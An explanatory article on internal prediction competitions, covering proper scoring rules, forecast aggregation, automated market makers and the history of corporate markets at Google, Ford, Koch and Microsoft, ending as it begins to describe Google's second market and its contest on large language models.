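# Internal prediction competitions at AI labs and what they teach about eliciting forecasts from researchers

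## How prediction competitions work and how forecasts are scored

In an internal prediction competition, an organisation's staff put probabilities on future events and earn points or prizes for accuracy. Companies have used such contests to forecast sales, product launches and project deadlines. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* traces the idea back to 1990, when the economist Robin Hanson built what was probably the first corporate prediction market, with 18 participants, for a hypertext startup called Project Xanadu. Google has since run two much larger systems, the second of which included a contest on large language models, and the AI company Anthropic has also launched one.

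Researchers at AI labs see unreleased models and half-finished experiments, so they may be the only people who can say how likely it is that next year's model will have some dangerous ability. Eliciting a forecast means getting them to state that likelihood as a number they believe. A competition only does this if forecasters do best by answering honestly, and most of the rules of these contests exist to ensure that.

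Prediction competitions take two forms. In a forecasting tournament, everyone gives probabilities for the same questions, and a scoring rule ranks them once the answers are known. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price can be read as a probability. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) divides the public websites the same way, with Kalshi and Polymarket running markets for money and Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collecting and scoring forecasts. Company markets mostly use play money, meaning points with no cash value, which *Prediction markets* (Collins) attributes to legal restrictions on real-money markets.

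### From a question to an answer

A lab that wants to know whether its next model will be good at hacking could ask forecasters, "Will the model solve at least 80% of the tasks in this named test by 30 June?" The question "Will the model be good at hacking by summer?" wouldn't work in a competition, because two honest people could look at the same model in July and disagree about the answer.

Even that needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how the organiser answers the question. Which version of the test counts? How many attempts does the model get at each task, and which team runs it? What happens if nobody gets round to running the test before the deadline? (People forget that last one a lot, and it's a nasty one, because a forecaster then has to guess at the testing team's calendar as well as the model's ability.)

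Public tournaments provide examples of well-specified questions. Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021) gives one from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2011: "Will North Korea launch a new multistage missile before May 10, 2014?" *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) uses questions from Metaculus, including whether a presidential candidate's net favourability would be above −8, according to the polling site 538, by 1 September 2024. The Metaculus question specifies a threshold, a date and a source, which leaves little room to argue about how it resolves.

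However, Collins points out that the outcomes a company cares about are often hard to write precisely into a contract, so organisers settle for a proxy. For example, a lab may want to know whether its model could help someone break into a hospital, but ask whether the model will score 80% on a test, because the score is the nearest thing that will have a clear answer by June.

Once the question opens, staff enter their probabilities and change them whenever they like. An engineer might start at 60%, see an early version of the model do well three weeks later, and move to 90%. The organiser keeps every forecast with its date. On 30 June the organiser checks whether the criteria were met, records a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, and calculates the scores.

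### The Brier score and why it pays to be honest

The best-known way of scoring is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. If someone says 90% and the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9² = 0.81. Saying 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, so an average above 0.25 is worse than always saying 50%. When forecasters change their minds, an organiser can score each day's forecast and take the average. For example, an engineer who spent 40 days at 60% and then 20 days at 90% on a model passing a test would score 0.11 if it passed. Staying at 60% throughout would have scored 0.16, so this method rewards moving early in the right direction.

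The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system": they studied how their bosses would grade them and forecast whatever would grade well, which wasn't always what they thought would happen. Brier wanted a grade that nobody could play. (The 1950 version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern yes-or-no figure. Anyone comparing Brier scores across papers should check which version they're looking at.)

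A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. It's easy to check that the Brier score qualifies. Say a researcher believes the chance of a pass is q but reports p. With probability q the model passes and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it fails and the score is p². So the score they should expect is

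q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

To find the best report, take the derivative with respect to p, which simplifies to 2(p − q). That is negative when p is below q, zero at p = q, and positive above it, so the expected score is lowest when the report equals the belief. Multiplying out the brackets gives a more useful version of the same fact:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only for an honest report. The second comes from the researcher's own uncertainty, and the report can't change it. A researcher who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected total penalty of 0.21. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive raises it to 0.30.

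Some scoring rules look sensible but don't reward honest forecasts. Suppose the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that distance. A researcher who believes 70% would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for answering 100%. Everyone who understood the rule would answer 0% or 100% to every question, and the lab would learn only which side of 50% people were on.

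Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This rewards honesty from people who want a good score, but someone who only wants to win first prize may do better by reporting something else.

### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It's also strictly proper, and lower is again better in this form. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.30 (using natural logarithms). At 99% the scores are 0.98 and 4.61, and at 99.9% they are 0.998 and 6.91. The Brier score can't go above 1, while the log score has no upper limit and is infinite for someone who said 100%. An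 organiser who uses the log score has to forbid forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%, or else accept that one mistake can leave a forecaster with a total score they can't recover from.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. It also warns that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Lower is better on both scores here. If 19 of 20 events happen, a forecaster who gave each event a 99.9% chance gets a better Brier score than one who gave each an 80% chance (0.05 versus 0.07), but a worse log score (0.35 versus 0.29).

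Both rankings are valid, but a lab that asks its staff whether a safeguard will hold should probably care a lot about the difference between 99.9% and 95%, which barely changes the Brier score.

### Calibration and luck

A score reflects several things, including calibration, which can also be measured separately. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should happen. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. It rained after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, so the forecaster knew something but was badly overconfident when giving high probabilities.

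Good calibration alone doesn't make someone a good forecaster. Knowing the base rate helps, but telling cases apart helps much more. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three days out of ten. Saying 30% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have shown which days were more likely to be wet. It would have scored 0.42 on the 1950 scale. The real forecasts, which picked out the wet days, scored a better 0.19.

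Luck also affects rankings, more than most leaderboards show. Lu cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a fair amount of random noise would beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time. In a company competition with only a dozen questions, luck mostly determines who comes first.

### Three researchers and their average

Suppose three researchers at the lab forecast whether the model will pass the test by 30 June, giving probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90%. Their average forecast is also 60%. Here is how each researcher and the average would score if the model passes and if it doesn't.

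| | Brier, model passes | Brier, model fails | Log, model passes | Log, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Mean of the three scores | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 1.19 |
| Score of the average forecast (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The average forecast scores better than the three forecasters do on average, whether the model passes or fails. On the Brier score the margin is 0.06 in both cases, because it always equals the variance of the forecasts. The more people disagree, the more the average gains over a typical member of the group. The optimist still beats the average if the model passes, and the pessimist does if it fails, but in May nobody knows which of them to listen to.

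Combining many people's forecasts into one number is called aggregation. The crudest method is a simple average, which can't correct an error that everyone shares. If three researchers have all seen the same misleading early result, their average will be just as misleading.

In a forecasting class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described a more elaborate method, which gives more weight to recent forecasts from people with good track records and then "extremizes" the result by pushing it further from 50%. The usual reason for extremizing is that each person has only part of the evidence, so the average is closer to 50% than the combined evidence would justify.

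A superforecaster is a forecaster whom the company Good Judgment has certified for top accuracy. According to Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?*, its network has nearly 200 professionals. The term originally referred to the top 2% of volunteers in Tetlock's part of the IARPA tournament. It is now the company's registered trademark, which Lu learned after using it for other organizations' forecasters.

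### How a market arrives at a price

A market combines forecasts into a single number without anyone calculating an average. For example, a contract might pay 1 point if the model passes the test and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks a pass is 75% likely values the contract at 0.75 points, so they'll buy at 0.60 and sell at 0.90.

In the simplest arrangement, staff trade with each other. The pessimist from the last example thinks the contract is worth 0.30 and offers to sell at 0.55. The optimist thinks it's worth 0.90 and accepts. Each expects to profit, and the latest price is now 0.55. Most stock exchanges work this way, matching buy and sell orders as they arrive. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) also describes the call market, which collects orders over a period and executes them together at one price. This helps when there are few traders.

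The market price isn't quite a probability. Collins cites the economist Charles Manski's argument that it depends on traders' budgets and appetite for risk as well as their beliefs. A researcher with 10,000 points and a strong opinion will move the price further than one who knows more but has only 200 points left.

A bigger problem for a company is that there may be nobody to trade with, especially on confidential questions, which limit who can see the market. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will take the other side of that person's bet, so no trade happens and the market never gets the information. Even when there are people who might trade, they have a reason to hesitate, because one person's gain is another's loss and a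 colleague who is keen to sell a contract may know something the buyer doesn't.

A scoring rule works well with one informed person, because it pays them for a good forecast. With a group, it produces many different forecasts and no obvious way to combine them. Hanson solved this by running a scoring rule as a market that always displays one current probability. Anyone can change that probability if they agree to pay the previous person according to how well the old number scores. In return, they are paid according to how well the new number scores, so they gain the difference if they improve the forecast and lose it if they make it worse.

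### The automated market maker

In practice this takes the form of an automated market maker, a program that will always buy or sell at a stated price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, works out the version based on the log score, which other companies and websites went on to adopt. The program keeps track of how many Yes contracts (y) and No contracts (n) it has sold, and computes a cost function:

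C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trade costs whatever it adds to C. The current price of a Yes contract is

price of Yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and the prices of Yes and No always add up to 1. The constant b is the organiser's choice and sets how hard it is to move the price.

In this example, b = 100 and the program has not sold any contracts yet, so both prices start at 0.50. A researcher buys 50 Yes contracts. C rises from 69.3 to 97.4, so the researcher pays 28.1 points, about 0.56 per contract, and the price of Yes rises to 0.62. If the model passes, the contracts pay 50 points and the researcher gains 21.9 points. If it fails, the researcher loses the 28.1 points.

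Those two results are log scores, calculated as b times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one. This gives 100 × ln(0.622/0.5) = 21.9 for a pass and 100 × ln(0.378/0.5) = −28.1 for a failure. So, as in a tournament with a log score, a researcher who cares about expected points and isn't planning a later trade should keep buying until the price equals the probability they believe.

The organiser subsidises the market, but its loss is capped. *LOPMM* (2026) gives that loss as b times the logarithm of the closing price over the opening price of whichever outcome occurs. If the market opens at 50–50, the loss can never exceed b × ln 2, or 69.3 points here, however many people trade. With play money the subsidy costs the company nothing, but the choice of b still matters. At b = 10, the same purchase of 50 contracts would have driven the price from 0.50 to above 0.99, so one enthusiastic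 trader could dominate the market. At b = 1,000, it would have raised the price only to 0.51, and the price would barely respond to news.

If the three researchers trade in this market in turn, again with b = 100, and each trades until the price matches their own belief, the pessimist lowers it to 0.30, the second researcher raises it to 0.60 and the optimist raises it to 0.90. The final price reflects only the optimist's belief because the optimist traded last. But that last trade wins 40.5 points if the model passes and loses 138.6 if it fails, so even an optimist should hesitate to make it, and the pessimist can return and push the price down again. The researchers may also learn from each other, since a price of 0.90 suggests that someone has evidence for a pass. Hanson expects the price to settle when nobody wants to take on more risk without new information. Where it settles depends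 on the traders' tolerance for risk and their budgets, and it need not be the simple average of 60%.

### Why a company would want scored forecasts

Companies already have people whose job is to know whether a project is on track. The case for a competition is based on two doubts about relying on them.

Knowledge in a company is scattered. The engineer who ran last night's test, the contractor who knows that the data is late and the manager who has seen the budget each know part of the answer, and no meeting includes all of them. Bad news is also slow to reach senior managers. Middle managers filter what their bosses hear, which helps when the bosses are busy but is less useful when the news reflects badly on the middle managers. A 2008 article in The New York Times described company markets in which staff bet anonymously, in virtual currency, on what they think will happen. If they expect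 a launch to be late, the price of a bet on an on-time launch drops, and the boss can see this without anyone having to report the delay in person.

Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes how a startup called Crowdcast persuaded a video game company to give hundreds of junior employees $10,000 each in play money to bet on the review scores of upcoming games. Their predictions were 32% more accurate, and accuracy fell as people got closer to the top of the company. One magazine story about one firm is weak evidence, but this is the pattern you'd expect if information wasn't reaching senior staff.

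Dardaman and Gupta add that a company learns who its good forecasters are, and that leaders who enter forecasts have to commit to a clear view. Having to commit also gives leaders a reason to dislike the idea. In *Fail Faster*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that project bosses oppose prediction markets because they expect unwelcome warnings about their projects. He hopes markets will one day be as standard as cost accounting. If hardly any firm kept accounts, proposing them would look like an accusation of theft, but since every firm does, a manager who wants to stop keeping them looks suspicious.

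Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021) recommends that companies not adopt internal prediction markets, except in limited contexts or for questions about the wider economy. Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with every reason to like the idea. The paper blames poor software, social disruption and the difficulty of writing questions that are both clear and informative, and it argues that academics are too optimistic about the benefits. None of these objections concerns the mathematics of scoring. A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to forecast honestly, but companies still need questions worth answering and managers who are willing to see the answers.

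## Google's first prediction market, 2005 to 2011, and the accuracy of company markets

In 2004 Bo Cowgill, a Google employee, read *The Wisdom of Crowds*, a popular book about group judgement, and posted a proposal for "Google Decision Markets" on an internal message board. According to Asterisk, three engineers offered to help and another colleague joined a few months later. They worked on the market in their "20% time", the share of the week that Google let staff spend on their own projects, and opened it to all employees in April 2005 as Prophit.

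Many companies tried similar markets. Prophit is more useful to study than most because Google gave economists the full trading data, with names removed, so we know how accurate the forecasts were and what kinds of traders made the bad ones.

### How Prophit worked

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, suggested copying the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university exchange where people had bet on US elections since 1988. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) describes the markets Google set up. Each market covered a question with two to five possible answers, exactly one of which would be right. Each answer had its own contract, which paid one "Gooble" of play money if that answer was right and nothing otherwise.

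Prophit had no automated market maker, so staff traded with each other and a buyer had to find a seller, although a few employees wrote trading robots that helped with this. Nobody could sell a contract they didn't own, but anyone could swap one Gooble for a full set of contracts, one per answer, and sell the ones they thought were overpriced. This also helped keep the prices of a question's answers from adding up to much more than 1 Gooble. If buyers were offering 0.50, 0.35 and 0.25 for the three answers to a question, a trader could pay 1 Gooble for the set, sell all three contracts for 1.10 and keep the difference. One employee's robot did this so often that it took part in about half of all trades in Prophit.

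Everyone got a new supply of Goobles each quarter. At the end of the quarter, Google converted the Goobles into raffle tickets and gave away prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. A poor forecaster could win the raffle, but someone with twice as many Goobles had twice as many tickets, so traders did best by trying to earn as many Goobles as possible on average. If the whole prize had gone to the top trader, people would have had a reason to gamble on long shots.

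Asterisk reports that about 20% of employees placed bets over three years, but the percentage depends heavily on whom you count. Cowgill and colleagues found 1,463 traders up to September 2007, about 14% of Google's headcount at the end of 2006. In their data, traders made up only 5% of the permanent staff and interns who had worked there at any point in the period. Traders were more likely than other employees to be programmers, and 12% of them subscribed to the company's poker email list, compared with 3% of all staff.

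A third of the markets were for fun, such as one on how well critics would rate the third *Star Wars* prequel. Other companies mostly avoided such questions, perhaps because they didn't want to look frivolous. At Google, trading in the fun and serious markets rose and fell together, which suggests that the fun ones weren't drawing people away from the serious ones. Cowgill told BusinessWeek that staff who came to bet on the football World Cup moved on to business questions (King 2006, *Workers, Place Your Bets*).

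The serious markets mostly covered product demand, deadlines, product quality and industry news. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) report that Prophit had markets on more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives. These objectives made unusually good questions because Google already required each one to have a number or a date, and staff could see whether the company had met it. The resolution criteria were therefore largely written before a market opened.

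Some objectives were too confidential for a market that everyone could see, and Google also kept Prophit away from advertising revenue. Bayesian Investor's *Prediction Markets Summit* (2005) records Cowgill's explanation that a market could spread inside information around the company, and that anyone who learned it might then have trouble trading Google shares legally. More accurate forecasts make this legal problem worse.

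### How well the prices matched what happened

Cowgill and colleagues analysed 70,706 trades made in 270 markets between April 2005 and September 2007. To check calibration, they sorted the trades into 20 groups by price and compared each group's average price with how often its contracts paid out. Prices were fairly close to payout rates, but likely answers were somewhat overpriced and unlikely ones somewhat underpriced.

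They call this bias slight, which seems to understate it a little. The line they fitted to the data implies that contracts trading at 90% paid out about 78% of the time, and those trading at 10% about 13%. By 2007, though, the bias was too small to distinguish from zero.

Optimism was the bigger problem. In the 157 markets where the researchers could say which answer would be better for Google, contracts on good outcomes were overpriced by about 10 percentage points compared with neutral ones. The bias was worse in markets with only two answers, where the better outcome for Google traded at 46% on average but happened 20% of the time. These averages count trades rather than questions, so a few busy markets have a lot of influence. Many of these questions were about quarterly objectives, and Google's official advice was to set objectives that the company would meet 65% of the time. Traders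 were less optimistic than that advice implied, but they still overestimated Google's chances.

The optimism was limited to things that Google's staff controlled. Traders were too optimistic by 21 points about product deadlines and quality, and by 18 points about company news, such as whether an office would open. Their forecasts of demand for Google's products showed no clear bias, and they were too pessimistic about outside events by about 10 points. Cowgill and Zitzewitz later separated deadlines from quality and found a bias of 24 points for deadlines, the largest of these biases, and no statistically clear bias for quality.

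A disappointing couple of years at Google probably doesn't explain why the forecasts looked optimistic. The company's share price more than tripled during the study, and most of that rise came in 2005, when the optimism was strongest.

It's hard to tell whether traders believed their optimistic prices or wanted to impress management. Team members and their friends tended to bet on good outcomes for their own projects, which fits either explanation. But after a day when Google's shares rose 2%, contracts on good outcomes were overpriced by another 4.4 points, and this effect disappeared a day later. Traders who wanted to impress management had no obvious reason to try harder after the shares rose, so at least some of the optimism was probably sincere. Newly hired staff were the most optimistic. Most of them had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they hadn't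 yet learned to treat a deadline as a goal rather than a forecast.

The bias fell from 21 points in 2005 to 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007, though the last two figures are too noisy to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave large trades more weight than small ones, the overall bias dropped to about 4 points, so people who bet heavily seem to have been less biased. Google's second market, Gleangen, later showed the same mix of good calibration and optimism, according to Asterisk.

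### Colleagues who sat together bet alike

The researchers checked whether Google employees who sat close together took the same side of a bet. Few studies of forecasting can test this, but Google had the latitude and longitude of its employees' desks.

Google employees who sat near each other tended to make similar bets. A trader was 12–20% more likely to be buying a contract than selling it if a colleague ten feet away already held it. The effect faded quickly with distance, and people on different floors of the same building bet no more alike than people in different cities. "Only 100 feet away, it's like a different city," the economist Eric Zitzewitz told the student newspaper The Dartmouth (*Google employees place bets, Zitzewitz analyzes data*, 2008). A five-foot wall between two desks made no difference, presumably because people can talk over it.

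Desk moves at Google provide good evidence that sitting together made people bet alike. American staff changed desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could test whether Google had simply seated like-minded people together. A trader's bets matched those of current office-mates and of people who had sat nearby three months earlier, but showed little relation to the bets of people who would sit nearby three months later. Working relationships mattered less, and friendship wasn't a strong predictor. One reason may be that many of the questions had little to do with people's main jobs, so people discussed them in idle conversation rather than in meetings.

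This matters for aggregation because averaging works best when people make different mistakes. Suppose 20 people make equally large errors, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2. The average of their forecasts is as reliable as the average of about four independent forecasters. In general, n people whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. The Google study measured the correlation between bets, not errors, and neighbours may agree because one of them has told the others something true. But if everyone in a row of desks has heard the same false rumour, counting their bets separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

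### Markets against experts at Google, Ford and Koch

Good calibration doesn't tell a company whether a market is worth having, since it may already have a forecaster who does better. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared market forecasts with experts' numbers at Google, the carmaker Ford and Koch Industries, a conglomerate that refines oil and makes basic materials. (The published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), which has almost the same title, calls Koch "Firm X".)

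The three companies ran very different markets. Ford's ran from May to December 2010, with 902 traders from relevant departments, and covered weekly sales and the appeal of possible new features. Koch's covered the economy, commodity prices and politics, and 57 of the 58 employees Koch hand-picked took part. They averaged about 220 trades each between 2008 and early 2013, although Koch offered no prizes, only publicity for the most successful traders. Ford and Koch both used Hanson's automated market maker.

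The comparison uses mean squared error, which is calculated like the Brier score but also works for quantities such as sales.

| Company | Forecast | Expert benchmark | Questions | Error below the expert's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six vehicle lines | Official sales forecast | 78 | 26% | 0.10 |
| Google | Demand, such as the number of Gmail users | Middle of the ranges an expert set for the market | 52 | 27% | 0.00004 |
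| Koch | Economic figures, divided into ranges | Middle of the ranges an expert set for the market | 185 | 8% | 0.002 |
| Koch | Economic figures, above or below a threshold | Threshold meant to give even odds | 296 | 9% | 0.002 |

The market forecasts had smaller errors in all four comparisons, but some benchmarks were easier to beat than others. At Google, the organisers asked someone like the Gmail product manager to divide the possible numbers of users into equally likely ranges, and the researchers treated the middle of those ranges as that person's forecast. Koch's experts did much the same. A product manager helping to set up a betting game may not have spent long on the ranges.

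Ford's experts were a serious test for the markets because the company plans production around their forecasts and has a long history of making them. The researchers took each market price from just before the official forecast came out, 11 days before the sales week began, so neither side had the advantage of later news. The markets' error was 26% lower, but with only 78 forecasts the p-value was 0.10, so a gap this large would occur about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. This is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than people suggest when they remember the result as "markets beat Ford's experts", as they tend to do.

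The Ford data also suggest that combining the market's forecast with the expert's would have been better than choosing one. The researchers found that the mix that best matched actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the expert 0.38, so the expert evidently knew things that the market price didn't reflect. At Google and Koch, the experts' forecasts added nothing useful once the market price was known.

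Ford's other markets did badly. Staff bet on whether possible features, such as a vacuum cleaner built into the car, would reach a set level of interest in focus groups. Prices below about 70% were much too high, and features that traders were lukewarm about seem never to have reached the required level. Ford changed the format after about two weeks, so nobody knows whether the traders would have improved. Ford later announced that it had dropped the vacuum and a bike carrier because of trading in these markets.

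### Why the biases faded

At Google, the optimism and the overpricing of likely answers had largely disappeared by the end of the study. In the early weeks, traders in Ford's sales markets moved prices too far from their starting values. This error also disappeared within the 13 weeks of data, although one wildly inaccurate market in the first week probably explains some of it.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz found two reasons for the improvement. Experienced traders tended to bet against the biases, and traders who lost kept leaving. Only 36% of the people who traded at Google in one quarter traded again in the next, and those with better results were more likely to return. Ford's sales markets showed the same pattern. The departure of losing traders helps prices but is less useful to a company that wants its weaker forecasters to learn.

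Koch's markets had almost no bias from the start, and few traders dropped out. The low bias may be due to the questions rather than the small, dedicated group of traders, because Koch asked only about outside events, and Google's traders weren't overly optimistic about those either. If Koch had asked its managers whether their own projects would finish on time, the results might have looked much more like Google's.

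There's also a potential conflict of interest, because Cowgill helped create Prophit and worked at Google until 2009, and Zitzewitz was a visiting scientist there for part of 2008. They did publish many unflattering results, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Microsoft

Hewlett-Packard ran some of the earliest company markets, between 1996 and 1999, to forecast sales of computer workstations. Kay-Yut Chen, who studied them with the economist Charles Plott, told King that the markets were more accurate than the official forecast in six cases out of eight. With only eight cases, the markets would have been more accurate in at least six about 14% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. In most cases the improvement was only a few percentage points, and Chen says this wasn't enough to justify a new process, so HP didn't adopt the markets.

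In a larger experiment at Intel, Benjamin Gillen, Charles Plott and Matthew Shum used a betting mechanism to forecast sales for 46 combinations of product and period. Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe this as roughly comparable in scale to Ford's 78. Most other company experiments have been much smaller, which limits confidence in the size of the benefit.

The best-known story about a late project comes from Microsoft. In August 2004 a manager asked the researcher Todd Proebsting to find out when a team would finish internal testing software that was officially due that November. Proebsting offered six bets on the completion date: before November, November, December, January, February, or later (Cherry, 2007, *Bet on It!*). The traders included the developers, managers from related teams, and programmers waiting for the software. Each trader got $50 to bet with.

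Proebsting told a meeting in December 2005 about a market, possibly this one, that had predicted a shipping date much better than the manager had. Bayesian Investor, who was there, noted that the price fluctuated at one point because traders thought the team might cut features to meet the deadline, and the contract didn't specify how the bet would resolve if the product changed a lot. A team can nearly always ship something by November, so a question about a deadline needs to define the finished product as well as the date.

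Microsoft later ran at least a dozen schedule markets. Berg (2007), in *Prediction Markets at Microsoft*, calls them "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so", and reports that the date with the highest price was usually right or next to the right one. But this evidence is anecdotal. Berg helped to run the markets, and so was well placed to judge them but not independent. Berg also acknowledges in the same presentation that there wasn't enough data for proper scoring and often no other forecast to compare the markets with. According to notes from the *Conference on Corporate Applications of Prediction/Information Markets* (2007), Berg saw the lack of well-designed case studies as an obstacle to wider use inside Microsoft.

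By 2009, when The Journal of Prediction Markets published *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, more than a hundred companies had run internal markets. Only a handful have published checkable results, and these probably aren't a random sample. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a famous failure. Markets like these might have had excellent records, but researchers don't have the data to score them.

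### The executive hire

For six quarters in a row, Google missed its objective of hiring a senior executive to lead an important new project. Traders on Prophit had priced the hire as very unlikely. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive brought up the betting and said, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." After the laughter, the executive said that management had looked into the problem, changed its plans for the team and decided what kind of candidate it wanted, and Google made the hire that quarter.

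This is the best example of Prophit being useful, but it's still an anecdote. Six failures in a row would probably have embarrassed management eventually even without a market. Cowgill told King in 2006 that senior executives looked at the prices somewhat regularly but didn't manage the company by them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether markets affected projects by choosing at random which objectives got one, but they calculated that Google had too few suitable objectives to detect an effect of plausible size.

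The episode also shows why a useful forecast can be hard to grade. Suppose that halfway through a quarter the price of a hire is 10%, and 10% is exactly right if nothing changes. The price alarms management, management fixes the problem, and the hire goes through. The forecast now gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is awful, even though it was correct when people made it and did just what the company wanted. A useless forecast of 90% that nobody acted on could have got the same score when the hire failed. (Google partly avoided this because its questions closed every quarter, so the company could settle the old bets before it acted on them. A question that stayed open for a year would have had more trouble.)

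The price becomes harder to interpret if traders expect management to react to it. Suppose everyone knows that an executive will step in if the price falls below 30%, and that this would raise the chance of a hire from 10% to 80%. Traders will buy below 30%, since the contract is then worth 80%, and sell above 30%, where the chance is only 10%. The price will therefore settle at 30%, although nobody believes that is the chance of a hire. It shows the threshold at which the executive will step in, but very little about the project.

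One solution is to ask a conditional question, such as "Will we make the hire if we don't change the plan?", and refund all bets if the plan changes. That gives traders a reason to report the 10%. But then the company never scores the forecasts that led to action, which are the ones it most wants to check. An AI lab would have the same problem if its staff forecast that a safeguard would fail and the lab then repaired it.

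Bets can also change outcomes for the worse. Berg mentions a worry at Microsoft that one person could delay a project's completion, and according to the Journal of Prediction Markets, an employee can sabotage a project much more easily than rescue one. Google's prizes, worth $25 to $100 per person, were too small to make this a serious temptation, but the risk is a reason to keep prizes modest.

### Why Prophit closed

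According to Asterisk, Google often tried out products on its own staff before releasing them, and Prophit's creators saw the internal market as a test version of a public one. Gambling law was the obstacle, because online betting was mostly illegal in the United States and a public Prophit could have had to comply with different rules in each of the 50 states.

Google planned to persuade a federal regulator to claim authority over prediction markets first. It chose the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures trading and had agreed in 1993 to leave the Iowa Electronic Markets alone. In May 2008 the commission asked for public comments on how to regulate such markets. Google hired lobbyists and got Yahoo and Microsoft to support a joint proposal, and in March 2010 Cowgill and the engineer Ilya Kirnos went to Washington to argue for it.

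By then the financial crisis had struck. Many people blamed it on poorly supervised financial products, so it was a terrible time to ask for permission to launch a new one. That July, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which greatly tightened financial regulation.

Because the team had no route to a public launch, it struggled to get engineers or money for more lobbying. Cowgill tried building Prophit's engine into a social network for Chinese users, but the forecasting feature didn't catch on and Google later cancelled the network. Most of the original team had left or moved on by then. Kirnos kept the internal markets going until the last ones paid out in mid-2011.

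Prophit closed because Google had judged it as a future public product, and the public product was never going to happen. Its forecasts had been improving for as long as anyone measured them, so poor accuracy was not the reason. In a 2012 email to the old team, Cowgill regretted closing Prophit and argued that the internal version had deserved to count as a real product, not just "a stepping stone to going public".

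Cowgill later told Asterisk that the team had aimed for as many users and as much buzz as possible, because that was how Google chose which public products to support. The team hadn't tried to sell Prophit to Google's own decision-makers. Cowgill now thinks it should have treated those managers as clients, as a business software company would, and given each of them a lot of help working out what to ask.

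## Google's second market and its contest on large language models

In 2018 Dan Schwarz, a Google engineer, came across Cowgill's email regretting the end of Prophit and wondered why nobody had built a market designed from the start for Google's own managers. By 2020 he had one running. In 2022 it hosted a contest on large language models (LLMs). The contest is the best documented case of an AI developer's staff forecasting AI inside their own company.

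The documentation is still thin, and most of it comes from Schwarz, who now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. Schwarz's history of the two Google markets, published in Asterisk, is unusually frank about failure, which makes it easier to believe, but outsiders have checked only small parts of it.

### A prototype at Waymo

Schwarz considered pitching a "Prophit 2.0" to Google's in-house incubator, but Cowgill and Varian had reservations about trying again. Schwarz instead took a job at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, and soon found a use for a prediction market there.

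Waymo measured safety with data from real driving, simulated driving and models. It had about 1,000 staff, and its divisions differed in their access to this data and in how they defined what they were measuring. Schwarz was working on a new metric, the chance of a collision during a particular manoeuvre, and asked engineers how much their projects would improve it. Their answers varied widely, which mattered because Waymo prioritised the projects it expected to improve safety most.

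Schwarz built a prototype in which staff forecast the team's safety metrics. These were good targets because Waymo was going to measure them anyway and the engineers disagreed about them.

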